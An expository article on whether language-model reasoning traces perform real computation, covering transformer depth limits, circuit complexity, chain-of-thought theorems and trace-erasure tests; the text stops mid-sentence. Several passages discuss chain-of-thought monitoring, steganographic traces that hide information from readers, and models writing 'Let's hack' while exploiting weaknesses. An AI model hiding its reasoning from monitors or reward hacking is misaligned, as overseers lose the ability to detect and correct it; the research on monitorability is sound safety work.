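# When a language model's written reasoning does real computation: serial limits of transformers and tests for post-hoc reasoning

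## What it means for written reasoning to matter to the answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, producing its answer to a question piece by piece. In the early 2020s, researchers found that many models answer hard questions better if they first write out some steps, called a chain of thought or a trace. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model specially trained to write long traces, and other developers followed with their own "reasoning models."

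Readers tend to take a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Sometimes it is, but in other cases the model could have given the same answer before writing any of it. The difference matters to developers, who use automated systems to check traces for signs of misbehaviour, and to anyone who wants to know how training affects traces. It comes from the way these models produce text.

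### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information for each position in the text from that position and the ones before it, and a small network then transforms the result. Leading models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay from September 2026. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks the next token.

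A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from bottom to top, and it produces one token. The program adds that token to the end of the text and starts the next pass.

Later passes can use some of what earlier passes computed. Attention in layer 50 reads what layer 49 produced at its own position and at earlier ones, so attention carries information forward through the text and up through the layers, never down. If a pass reaches an intermediate result only in layer 80, later passes can first use it in layer 81, when few layers remain to process it. For layer 1 to work on the result, the model has to write it down, because the token chosen at the top of one pass enters at the bottom of the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and safety institutes, therefore describes the trace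 as a form of working memory and the only way for information to flow from later layers to earlier ones.

Computation is serial when each step needs the result of the previous one. A model's fixed depth limits how much serial computation it can do before producing a token, and complexity theory makes that limit precise. A 100-layer model that answers immediately with a single token can run at most 100 layers in series. If it first writes a 500-token trace, the series can reach about 50,000 layers. Each token passes on little information, though. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector inside the model holds thousands of numbers.

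A looped transformer can do more serial computation in one forward pass because it feeds the output of a group of layers back into the same group before it writes a token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its vectors through the same 22 layers twice, making each forward pass 44 layers deep. With a fixed number of loops, the depth is still limited, and a longer serial computation must still go through written tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may work this way. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) presents the loops as fact, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed them. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only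 that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which, as Raschka points out, would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

### Where the words of a trace come from

A model learns to write in stages. In pretraining, it processes a very large amount of mostly human text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that define its layers) to make each actual next token more probable. The model thus learns to imitate the text, which includes people thinking aloud. Astral Codex Ten attributes models' ability to reason in writing partly to those examples. Developers can then use the same procedure to fine-tune the model on example traces, a smaller collection of questions with worked solutions.

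In reinforcement learning, the model has no text to copy. It writes its own traces and answers, a scoring program assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on the trace, for example 1 for the right number and 0 for anything else. Korbak and colleagues compare a trace under this kind of training to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a well-rewarded answer. They also expect habits from pretraining to persist, so that models by default keep using words in their traces much as people do.

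### From trace to answer, and from computation to trace

People who ask whether a trace is "real" reasoning may be asking whether the text affects the answer, so that a different trace would have led to a different answer, or whether it accurately describes what happened inside the model. A trace can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses a diagram in which the prompt X produces the trace Z, and X and Z together produce the answer O. The prompt can therefore affect the answer directly as well as through the trace, because the model can still read the prompt when it answers. A central quantity in the paper is the conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X), which measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the prompt.

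The quantity I(Z;O|X) matters for monitoring, but it can be zero even when the model needs its trace. For example, a model might multiply without error when it writes out its working and fail when it can't. With its working, it gives the same answer to a given question every time, so the trace adds no information about the answer beyond what the prompt provides, and the quantity is zero. Observation alone cannot reveal that the model depends on its trace, so an experimenter has to change the trace and see what happens to the answer.

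Faithfulness concerns the link from a model's internal computation to its trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Davies and Bearman describe two ways in which a trace can influence the answer and still be unfaithful. In the first, scaffolding, the model needs the forward passes that come with writing, but the words do not reflect what those passes compute. In the second, steganography, the choice and order of words carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see. In both cases the trace would mislead a reader, even though removing it would harm the model's performance.

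Monitorability, a more practical notion, is how well a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) frames it as whether a monitor, which may be a person or another program, can use the trace to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains that monitorability requires only that the property of interest can be detected, whereas faithfulness requires the reasoning to causally reflect the decision. Korbak and colleagues mention misbehaving models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces. Such a phrase alerts a monitor even if the rest of the trace gives a wrong account of how the model found the weakness it exploits. Conversely, an accurate trace in a private shorthand would be faithful but would not help a monitor that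 cannot read it.

### Needed, used, decorative and post-hoc

Four further terms describe what a trace does for an answer. In an invented example that shows how they differ, a model multiplies 4,738 by 6,295. Its trace contains the partial products 28,428,000, 947,600, 426,420 and 23,690, and their sum, 29,825,710.

A trace is *needed* if the model could not reach its accuracy on the task without it. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 four-digit multiplications right when it writes out the partial products, and 3 of 100 when it must answer immediately. This model needs its traces for this task, but that is little evidence that multiplication in general requires them. A circuit of constant depth can multiply whole numbers, and a stronger model might multiply four-digit numbers without writing anything before the answer.

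A trace is *used*, or load-bearing, if its content causally affects the answer. To test this, an experimenter could change 947,600 to 957,600 in the trace and let the model finish. If the model then answers 29,835,710, which is exactly 10,000 too large, its answer depended on the number written in the trace.

A trace, or a single step in it, is *decorative* if someone can change or remove it without changing the answer. Suppose the model adds a remark that the product must end in 0, because 8 times 5 is 40. If the answer stays the same when the experimenter deletes or alters the remark, the remark is decorative, even if the model needs the trace as a whole. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test individual steps for this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They slightly change the numbers in one step, ask for the answer immediately, and record how much the model's confidence in its original answer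 changes. Altering a step can have little effect simply because earlier steps already contain the information the model needs. They therefore repeat the test with the numbers in those earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step can guide the model to the answer when the earlier steps no longer support it.

When asked for the capital of Australia, the same model writes that Sydney is the largest city, that Sydney and Melbourne were rivals, that the country built a new capital as a compromise, and that the answer is therefore Canberra. It also answers Canberra without a trace, so the trace is not needed. If no rewording or deletion changes the answer, the trace is also decorative.

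The trace is probably also *post-hoc*, meaning the model had already determined the answer internally before it wrote the reasoning. The trace still comes before the answer on the page, but Lanham and colleagues warn that this order does not make it a cause of the answer. In the multiplication, by contrast, the model has not determined 29,825,710 internally until most of the partial products are written.

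Post-hoc reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues hold that neither implies the other. If the model retrieved the name Canberra from memory, its story about the compromise misrepresents how it reached the answer. If it had instead written "I remember that the capital is Canberra", that sentence would also have been post-hoc, but it would have been accurate.

The Australian question can also produce a trace that the model uses but doesn't need. Suppose the experimenter inserts a sentence saying that Parliament sits in Melbourne, as it did until 1927, and the model then answers Melbourne. The inserted sentence determined the answer, even though the model would have answered correctly without writing anything. Deleting a trace therefore tests what the model can work out in its layers alone, while corrupting it introduces a different answer, which the model may adopt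 even when it didn't need the trace. The change to Melbourne also suggests that the original answer was less firmly settled than it seemed from deletion alone.

The inference is safer in the other direction. If a model needs a trace to succeed at a task, and it succeeds, it must be using the trace. If its answers did not depend on the trace, they would stay the same when the trace was removed, and so would its accuracy. In the multiplication example, accuracy falls from 98 to 3 per cent, so the answer goes from right to wrong on at least 95 questions in 100. Extra tokens also give a model more positions at which to compute, so deleting the trace might lower accuracy even if the words were irrelevant. But extra positions alone are not enough for a long serial computation, because tokens fixed in advance, such as a row of dots, cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the first. The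 model has to write something that depends on what it has computed so far, though a person may not be able to understand it.

Korbak and colleagues draw a related distinction between a *necessity* to think out loud, on tasks that a model cannot complete otherwise, and a *propensity* to do so on tasks that it could complete without a trace. Only necessity supports the inference above, since a trace that the model did not need may or may not influence the answer. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argues that researchers have overstated the case against faithful traces by concentrating on tasks that require no trace, where a model's reasoning can be "just performative". If he is right, experiments on easy questions are a poor guide to how traces work on hard ones.

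### What an outcome reward can select

The same distinction matters for training. An outcome reward can favour one trace over another only if they earn different rewards. Suppose the model attempts each question eight times. All eight attempts at the Australian question end in Canberra and earn the same reward, whether the justification mentions a compromise, a parliament or nothing relevant, so the reward gives no basis for preferring one justification. On the multiplication, attempts with sound partial products earn 1 and attempts with a slip earn 0, so training can favour the kind of writing that leads to the right product. A trace that is used but not needed falls in between. If an occasional trace leads the model to answer Melbourne, training can discourage that trace while leaving the harmless ones alone. Outcome reward should therefore shape traces strongly on tasks that need them,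 and leave traces on other tasks close to the text the model learned to imitate. This prediction covers only the reward's direct effect, because training on one task changes weights that the model uses on every other, and habits learned on hard problems may well appear in its answers to easy ones.

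## What a transformer can compute in one pass and with intermediate tokens

A model must write intermediate tokens to solve a task that requires more serial computation than one forward pass can perform. To compare what a task requires with what a pass can perform, researchers use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory or hardware they require. They translate the transformer into a Boolean circuit, a simpler object that mathematicians have studied for decades, and apply existing results about circuits.

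### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit passes a fixed number of input bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. The wires form no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other can run in parallel, so depth measures how long the computation takes given enough hardware.

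Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so a problem with inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity classes group problems by how fast these circuits grow with n. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Under logarithmic growth, doubling n adds only a fixed amount.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
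| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits with added majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Parity: deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, whose gates take at most two inputs | Composing a list of permutations of five objects |
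| L | A computer whose working memory grows logarithmically with n | Deciding whether a path joins two points in an undirected network |
| P | A computer whose running time grows polynomially with n | Working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains the one above it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Nobody has proved that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, or even than P, although most complexity theorists believe both.

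### Composing permutations of five objects

A permutation of five objects is a way to rearrange them. For example, the list 2 3 1 4 5 means that the object in place 2 moves to place 1, the object in place 3 moves to place 2, and the object in place 1 moves to place 3, while the objects in places 4 and 5 stay where they are. Composing several permutations means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as applying them in order.

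Applying the permutation 2 3 1 4 5 to the row ABCDE gives BCADE. Next, 1 2 4 5 3 rotates the last three letters to give BCDEA, and 5 2 3 4 1 swaps the two ends to give ACDEB. The single permutation 1 3 4 5 2 would take ABCDE to ACDEB directly. The order of the three permutations matters, since applying them in reverse gives BDEAC, but the grouping does not. For example, combining the last two into 3 2 4 5 1 and applying that to BCADE also gives ACDEB.

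Permutations can be grouped in any way when they are composed, so a list of 64 doesn't have to be worked through from left to right. Composing neighbours in pairs leaves 32 permutations, and further rounds leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. This tree uses 63 compositions, as many as the left-to-right method, but it finishes in 6 levels instead of 63 steps. A list of 128 takes 7 levels and a list of a million takes 20. Because the number of levels grows with the length of the list, a machine of fixed depth that follows this method will fail once the list is long enough.

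The tree does not prove that every method fails. Composing four permutations at a time would need only 3 levels for 64 permutations. Some similar problems even have a shortcut of constant depth. To add a long list of numbers modulo 7, a circuit with majority gates can compute the whole sum at once and take the remainder. Permutations of up to four objects break down into stages of this kind of counting, but permutations of five do not. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on a theorem that David Barrington published in 1986. It shows that AC0 circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations of five objects, so that the answer depends on whether the list puts every object back in its place. If TC0 circuits could compose such lists, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would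 be the same.

The task is much easier if the model writes the product of the first two permutations, then of the first three, and so on to the end of the list. Each new token depends only on the previous product and the next permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, so each step is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, however long the list is.

### Why one forward pass stays within TC0

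In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a constant-depth threshold circuit, which is built from majority-type gates, can reproduce a transformer's forward pass. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that the vector at each position holds a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens (logarithmic precision). A vector of that size can encode any position in the text but not the whole text.

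The proof works because the vectors are small. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can have one AND gate for each input and use OR gates to produce the right output bits. This lookup circuit has depth 3. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a function of 20 bits, it contains about a million AND gates but takes no more time than a smaller table would.

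With such lookups, the circuit reproduces one layer as follows:

1. It computes how strongly each position attends to every other. Each score depends on two vectors, so a lookup of depth 3 is enough, and the circuit computes all the scores in parallel.
2. It adds up the scores for each position, to find the total by which it must divide them. Threshold gates can add n short numbers in a constant depth, written d⊕.
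3. It multiplies each vector by its share of the attention, with another lookup of depth 3.
4. It adds the weighted vectors, again in depth d⊕.
5. It applies the layer's small network, which works on one position at a time, with a last lookup of depth 3.

One layer therefore takes depth 9 + 2d⊕. Turning the tokens into vectors at the start takes another 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. This depth does not depend on the input length n; only the circuit's width grows with n. A model with 100 layers becomes a circuit of depth 903 + 200d⊕ whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

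Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a machine with logarithmic memory can print the right circuit given only the input length n. This condition, called uniformity, rules out circuit families that have a different set of answers built into each circuit. Without it, even AC0 would include problems that no algorithm can solve, and comparisons with classes such as L and P would mean little.

If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compose permutation lists of every length in one pass, whatever its weights. The theorem concerns exact solutions, so a model that gets most lists right but fails on some does not contradict it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. This parallelism lets developers train transformers efficiently on huge amounts of text, but it also keeps a forward pass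 shallow.

### Why constant precision lowers the limit to AC0

Computers store each of a model's numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16, regardless of the text's length. Li and colleagues therefore studied transformers with constant precision. They also rounded after every addition, as real hardware does, whereas earlier proofs had in effect added all the numbers exactly and rounded once at the end. They proved that a constant-depth transformer with these limits can solve only problems in AC0.

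The difficult part of the proof is the long sum inside attention. With a fixed number of bits, the running total can take only a fixed number of values, and each new number moves it from one value to another. Although this makes the sum look as serial as a list of permutations, rounded addition preserves order: if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. Adding the same number repeatedly can therefore move the total in one direction until it stops, but can't return it to a value it has left, whereas rotating five objects five times returns each to its starting place. Li and colleagues show that AC0 circuits can simulate any process with this order-preserving property.

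Parity is outside AC0, so a constant-precision transformer must fail at it in one pass on long enough inputs. It must also fail at composing permutations, because parity can be reduced to that problem. If each 1 becomes a swap of the first two objects and each 0 changes nothing, the objects end in their original places exactly when the number of 1s is even. The limit on composing permutations is therefore proven at constant precision, but at logarithmic precision it depends on the unproven belief that TC0 differs from NC1.

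Real models fall somewhere between the two assumptions. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, uses a 16-bit format with no number between 256 and 258, so it cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. On short inputs, however, 16 bits are about as good as logarithmic precision, and small 16-bit models in their experiments learned to add numbers modulo 7. Li and colleagues also proved that logarithmic-precision transformers with rounding after each step are in TC0 if they use fixed-point numbers, but the question remains open for floating-point numbers, which language models use.

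### What intermediate tokens add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal let a transformer write t(n) tokens before it answers an input of length n. Writing CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems it can then solve, they proved:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about t(n) steps, and SPACE contains those it solves with the stated amount of memory. A model with t(n) written tokens can thus do at least the work of t(n) machine steps. A Turing machine can also simulate the model by storing the trace and recomputing each forward pass as needed. This simulation takes roughly t(n)² + n² steps, which gives another upper limit on what the model can solve.

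*Logarithmically many tokens* add little. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound places such a model within L, and they found no concrete problem that so short a trace would help solve. Li and colleagues give a tighter bound. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a trace of ten binary tokens can take only 1,024 forms. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. The number of possible traces is polynomial in the input length, so the circuit needs only polynomial size and constant depth. The model therefore remains in AC0 at constant precision, or in TC0 at logarithmic precision with fixed-point numbers.

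A transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it writes *linearly many tokens*, meaning a trace about as long as the input. An automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed, finite set. An automaton with 120 states, one for each possible running product, can compose permutations of five objects. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records the current state. Attention retrieves the next input symbol, and the layer's small network computes the new state from that symbol and the old state. The sets of strings that automata can recognize are called the regular languages, and a transformer cannot recognize all of them in one forward pass unless TC0 equals NC1.

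*Polynomially many tokens* allow a transformer to solve exactly the problems in P. Each token records one step of a Turing machine: the state it enters, the symbols it writes and the direction it moves along its tape. The model doesn't store the tape. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the model adds up all the past moves to find that position, then looks for the most recent token that wrote there. A trace whose length grows as n² is enough to decide whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

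These positive results hold for a slightly idealized transformer. Each attention head divides its attention evenly among only the highest-scoring positions, and each part of a layer can normalize only a chosen portion of its input vector. The Turing machine simulation also requires attention at each position to exclude that position itself. The upper limits do not depend on these conditions.

Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem about circuits. With T intermediate tokens, a constant-depth transformer of constant precision can solve any problem that circuits of size T can solve, and the length of its vectors needs to grow only logarithmically with the length of the input. The model writes the value of one gate per token, with each gate coming after the gates it depends on. The encoding of each position stores the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches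 the values of those inputs, the layer's small network combines them, and the model writes the result.

Suppose a circuit has inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, one gate that computes NOT x₁, and a second that computes the AND of that result and x₂. The model first writes 1, the value of NOT x₁. In the next forward pass it reads this token together with x₂ and writes 1 again, which is the answer. Since the first gate's value is already written down, all the model's layers are available for the second gate, so a circuit of any depth requires no more depth from the transformer than a single gate does. Li and colleagues store the circuit in the position encodings and so allow a different model for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths.

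A row of dots cannot pass on a gate's value in this way, but *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) finds that such tokens can add computational power of another kind.

### Experiments with small transformers

Li and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers from scratch, varying the number of layers and the length of the problems. Each run lasted up to a million steps, with 64 newly generated examples per step. They compared three training settings, starting with *base*, in which the model learned only from the final answers. In the *cot* setting, it learned to write the intermediate results before the answer. In the *hint* setting, it had to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions in the input but could not read them back. The *hint* setting controls for the possibility that a trace helps only because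 it gives the model more information during training.

They used four tasks:

- Modular addition is adding a list of numbers and taking the remainder. It belongs to TC0, so in theory a shallow model can do it in one pass.
- Permutation composition is the task described above, with the running products as intermediate results.
- Iterated squaring starts from a number r and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder on division by a prime p. Starting from 3 with p = 11, the results are 9, 4, 5 and 3. Cryptographers rely on a conjecture that, for suitable moduli, no parallel method is substantially faster than doing the squarings one after another.
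- The circuit value problem asks for the output of a randomly generated circuit. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in P.

Models with few layers could do modular addition from hints at moderate lengths, though a trace helped much more on long lists. On the other three tasks, a trace always worked better than hints or answers alone, especially for models with few layers. Without a trace, accuracy on permutations mostly stayed near 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. A single-layer model could do iterated squaring with a trace.

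The comparison with hints is the most informative, because the hint models were trained on the same intermediate results as the cot models and still did worse. Unlike the cot models, they could not take those results back in as input at the first layer. Li and colleagues gave the cot models a correct trace and measured how often they predicted every token in it, which if anything understates how often the models would reach the right answer on their own. They also used prime moduli for iterated squaring, which do not exactly meet the conditions of the cryptographic conjecture, so failure on that task is weaker evidence that the problem is serial.

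### Short inputs, deeper models and loops

All these limits apply to inputs that grow without bound while the model stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may easily solve a hard problem when the input length n is small. The list of 64 permutations needs a tree of only 6 levels, and many models have far more layers than that. Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer whose depth grows as log n can simulate any finite automaton, but with different weights for each input length.

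Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed that requirement in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They proved that a transformer with fixed weights that repeats a block of layers about log n times can recognize any regular language and decide whether two points in a network are connected. An ordinary transformer can also do this, up to a certain input length, if its layers carry out the same repeated operations. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to recognize regular languages on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for strings of up to 440,000. If each permutation takes up one token, 32 layers are enough for the list of 64. Their method is certain to work up to these lengths, and a better method might work on longer strings.

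Under the usual conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth can recognize regular languages on inputs of growing length n only if its vectors widen faster than any polynomial in n or it writes a trace that grows faster than log n. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on regular languages that are hard to parallelize, and found that the depth needed for successful training grew with log n, much as their theory predicts.

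Nobody has proved that every such problem requires at least logarithmic depth. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) relates transformers to networks of computers that work in rounds and exchange messages between rounds. Every known method for solving connectivity in sparse graphs on such a network seems to need a number of rounds proportional to log n. Theorists have assumed that no faster method exists and derived other limits from that assumption.

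A looped transformer can carry out the tree of permutations almost exactly. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single layer, repeated log₂ n times (rounded up), can compose n permutations of five objects, or n elements of any other finite group. The list of 64 takes 6 loops. The layer needs two attention heads, vectors of 42 numbers and a small network with 14,442 internal units, of which 14,400 correspond to the entries in the table of pairs.

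In their experiments, depth mattered far more than the number of weights. They trained models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. On sums of 32 numbers, an ordinary 12-layer model answered every question correctly and a one-layer model answered none correctly. Repeating that single layer 12 times raised accuracy to 99.6 per cent, with a twelfth of the larger model's layer weights. They also proved that a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of another transformer's trace by running m loops over m blank tokens. It passes each intermediate result to the next position inside the model instead of writing it out.

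This last theorem means that a task can need serial computation without needing a readable trace. If developers can add loops as the problem grows, the model doesn't have to write intermediate tokens, but with a fixed number of loops the earlier limits still apply. A claim that a task needs a trace therefore has to specify the problem's length and the model's depth.

### What a model can express and what it can learn

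The theorems so far are about expressivity, that is, whether any set of weights solves a problem. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their impossibility results therefore hold however a model is trained, but their positive results don't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Even if some weights solve a problem with the help of a trace, a model may never learn to write that trace.

A trace can also let a model learn a task that it could compute in one pass. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied a version of parity in which the answer depends on only k of the n input bits, and the model has to discover which ones. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the input 0 1 0 1 0 has an even number of 1s in those positions, so the answer is 0. The trace gives the parity of the first secret bit, which is 0, and then of the first two, which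 is 1.

A one-layer transformer with logarithmic precision can provably express this function without a trace. But if it is trained without the trace, and the training procedure has too little memory to retain much information about past examples, the number of examples needed to do better than guessing grows exponentially with k. When the training data includes the trace, a number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough to reach perfect accuracy. These theorems apply to simplified transformers and to values of k somewhat smaller than n.

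Without a trace, a model that has found two of three secret positions does no better than one that has found none, because two of the bits give no clue to the answer. It has to search among combinations of positions, of which there are 4,060 for 3 secret positions out of 30 and more than 155 million for 15 out of 30. In a trace, each token depends on only the previous token and one input bit, so that bit stands out from the rest and training can find the positions one at a time. In experiments with a four-layer model and 30 input bits, Wen and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew exponentially with the number of secret bits, k, when there was no trace, and linearly when there was one.

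A trained model may thus need its trace for a task that the same architecture, with different weights, could solve in one pass. Only an experiment on that particular model can show whether it still needs the trace after learning the task. Similarly, the models in Li and colleagues' permutation experiments failed without a trace, but on short lists this could be because training did not find the tree, even if the models had enough layers for it.

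Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, describe another benefit for learning that is unrelated to serial depth. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the error of a model trained on D examples is at most roughly proportional to N^(2/d) × D^(−1/d), where d measures how many independent ways the inputs can vary. A trace replaces the one large choice with several smaller ones, and their errors add up. If d is 4 and there are 4,096 possible answers, choosing directly gives an error bound proportional to 64. Four steps with 8 options each lower it to about 11, but twelve steps with 2 options each give about 17. With only 4 possible answers, splitting the choice into two steps raises the bound from 2 to about 2.8.

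The formula depends on strong assumptions, including that the training data cover all answers equally and that every step is equally easy to learn from the same number of examples. In tests on image classification and artificial data, Nadgir and colleagues found that error grew with the number of options roughly as the formula predicted. Their argument gives a reason why a trace might improve accuracy on a problem that is not serial, such as picking one item from a long list, and why a longer trace might make the same model worse.

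## Erasing the reasoning on tasks that provably need it

The theorems about intermediate tokens show that some transformer, with suitable weights, can solve a serial problem by writing a trace. They don't show how well an already trained model would do without its trace. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove limits for that case in *Ceiling of a Task*. The limits depend on the task and hold for every transformer of fixed depth, whether it learned from example traces, from rewards or in some other way.

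### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues call a circuit shallow if it belongs to TC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. They also give it random bits as extra inputs, because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. The *ceiling* of a task is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it:

shallow(n; d, s) = the highest probability that C(x, r) = y(x), over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most n^s

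Here x is a random input of length n, y(x) is its correct answer and r is the random bits. Without the limits d and s, a large enough circuit could score 1 at any single length by storing every answer in a table. A task has a low ceiling if, for every fixed d and s, the best accuracy is low once n is large enough.

The examples are again lists of permutations. The group S5 contains all 120 permutations of five objects, and A5 contains the 60 even ones, which an even number of swaps can produce. He and colleagues also use two groups of 60 elements as controls: Z60, which is addition modulo 60, and A4 × Z5, which pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5. The task is always to combine a list of n elements into a single element.

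| Lists | Guessing rate | Ceiling | Degree of seriality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random elements of Z60 or A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| Elements of A5, almost always with at most three that move anything | Depends on the lists | Approaches 1 | Inherently serial |
| Random elements of S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| Random elements of A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

A task is *inherently serial* if no family of shallow circuits solves every input. A task can meet this condition even if a shallow circuit fails on only a few inputs, so a model may still be almost perfectly accurate without a trace. Suppose that all but a fraction 2^(−n) of lists of n permutations contain at most three that move anything. A shallow circuit can find those three by counting and look up their product in a table of 60³ = 216,000 entries. With 20 permutations, it fails on fewer than one list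 in a million. The remaining lists are as hard as ever, but they are too rare to affect accuracy much.

A task is *average-case serial* if its ceiling stays at least a fixed amount below 1 on long inputs. With random lists from S5, a shallow circuit can count the odd permutations, and this count determines whether the product is even or odd. That rules out half of the 120 possible products, so guessing among the remaining 60 is right 1/60 of the time, twice the rate of blind guessing. In general, if a shallow circuit can narrow the answer to m candidates, the ceiling is at least 1/m.

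A *maximally serial* task lacks even partial shortcuts of this kind, and the ceiling equals the guessing rate apart from a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. The evidence that A5 is such a task comes from *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014), a cryptography paper about protecting a circuit's secrets from an attacker who can measure its wires. Miles and Viola proved that, if TC0 differs from NC1, small TC0 circuits can barely distinguish random lists from lists with a particular product. A circuit that predicted products better than chance could distinguish them.

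He and colleagues also prove the ceiling directly, by turning a circuit that is slightly better than chance into a perfect one. For any list g₁, …, gₙ, they draw random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. When the new list is multiplied out, every h in the middle cancels with its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁⋯gₙ)hₙ. The new list is completely random whatever the original was, so the circuit keeps its small advantage on it. Undoing h₀ and hₙ turns the circuit's output into a guess at the original product. A larger circuit can make many such guesses in parallel and identify the right product by comparing them with the small circuit's known error pattern. This larger circuit would still be shallow and would solve every list, which would contradict the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

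This proof assumes a slightly stronger conjecture than usual, that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length rather than just at infinitely many. For constant-precision transformers, parity can replace A5. The ceiling is then 1/2, apart from a tiny term, and the proof needs no conjecture.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

The three theorems rest on a lemma about *constant-pass pipelines*. Such a pipeline produces an answer in a fixed number of stages, each of which is either one forward pass of the model or another shallow computation. A forward pass is a circuit whose depth does not depend on n. To sample a token, the circuit adds up the probabilities in order and picks the first token at which the total exceeds a random number, which adds only constant depth. Joining the stages adds their depths, so five stages of depth 1,000 make a circuit of depth 5,000 whether the input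 has a hundred tokens or a million. The whole pipeline is therefore shallow, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

**Necessity** concerns what happens when an experimenter lets the model write its trace, replaces it and makes the model answer. He and colleagues call the replacement *erasing* if it does not depend on the trace. It could be a row of filler tokens, random tokens, the question repeated, or nothing at all. The model ran many passes to write the original trace, but none of their results reach the answer. The answer is thus distributed as if it came from a two-stage pipeline, with one stage to write the replacement and one to answer, and the accuracy is at or below the ceiling. The accuracy lost is the *load-bearing gap*:

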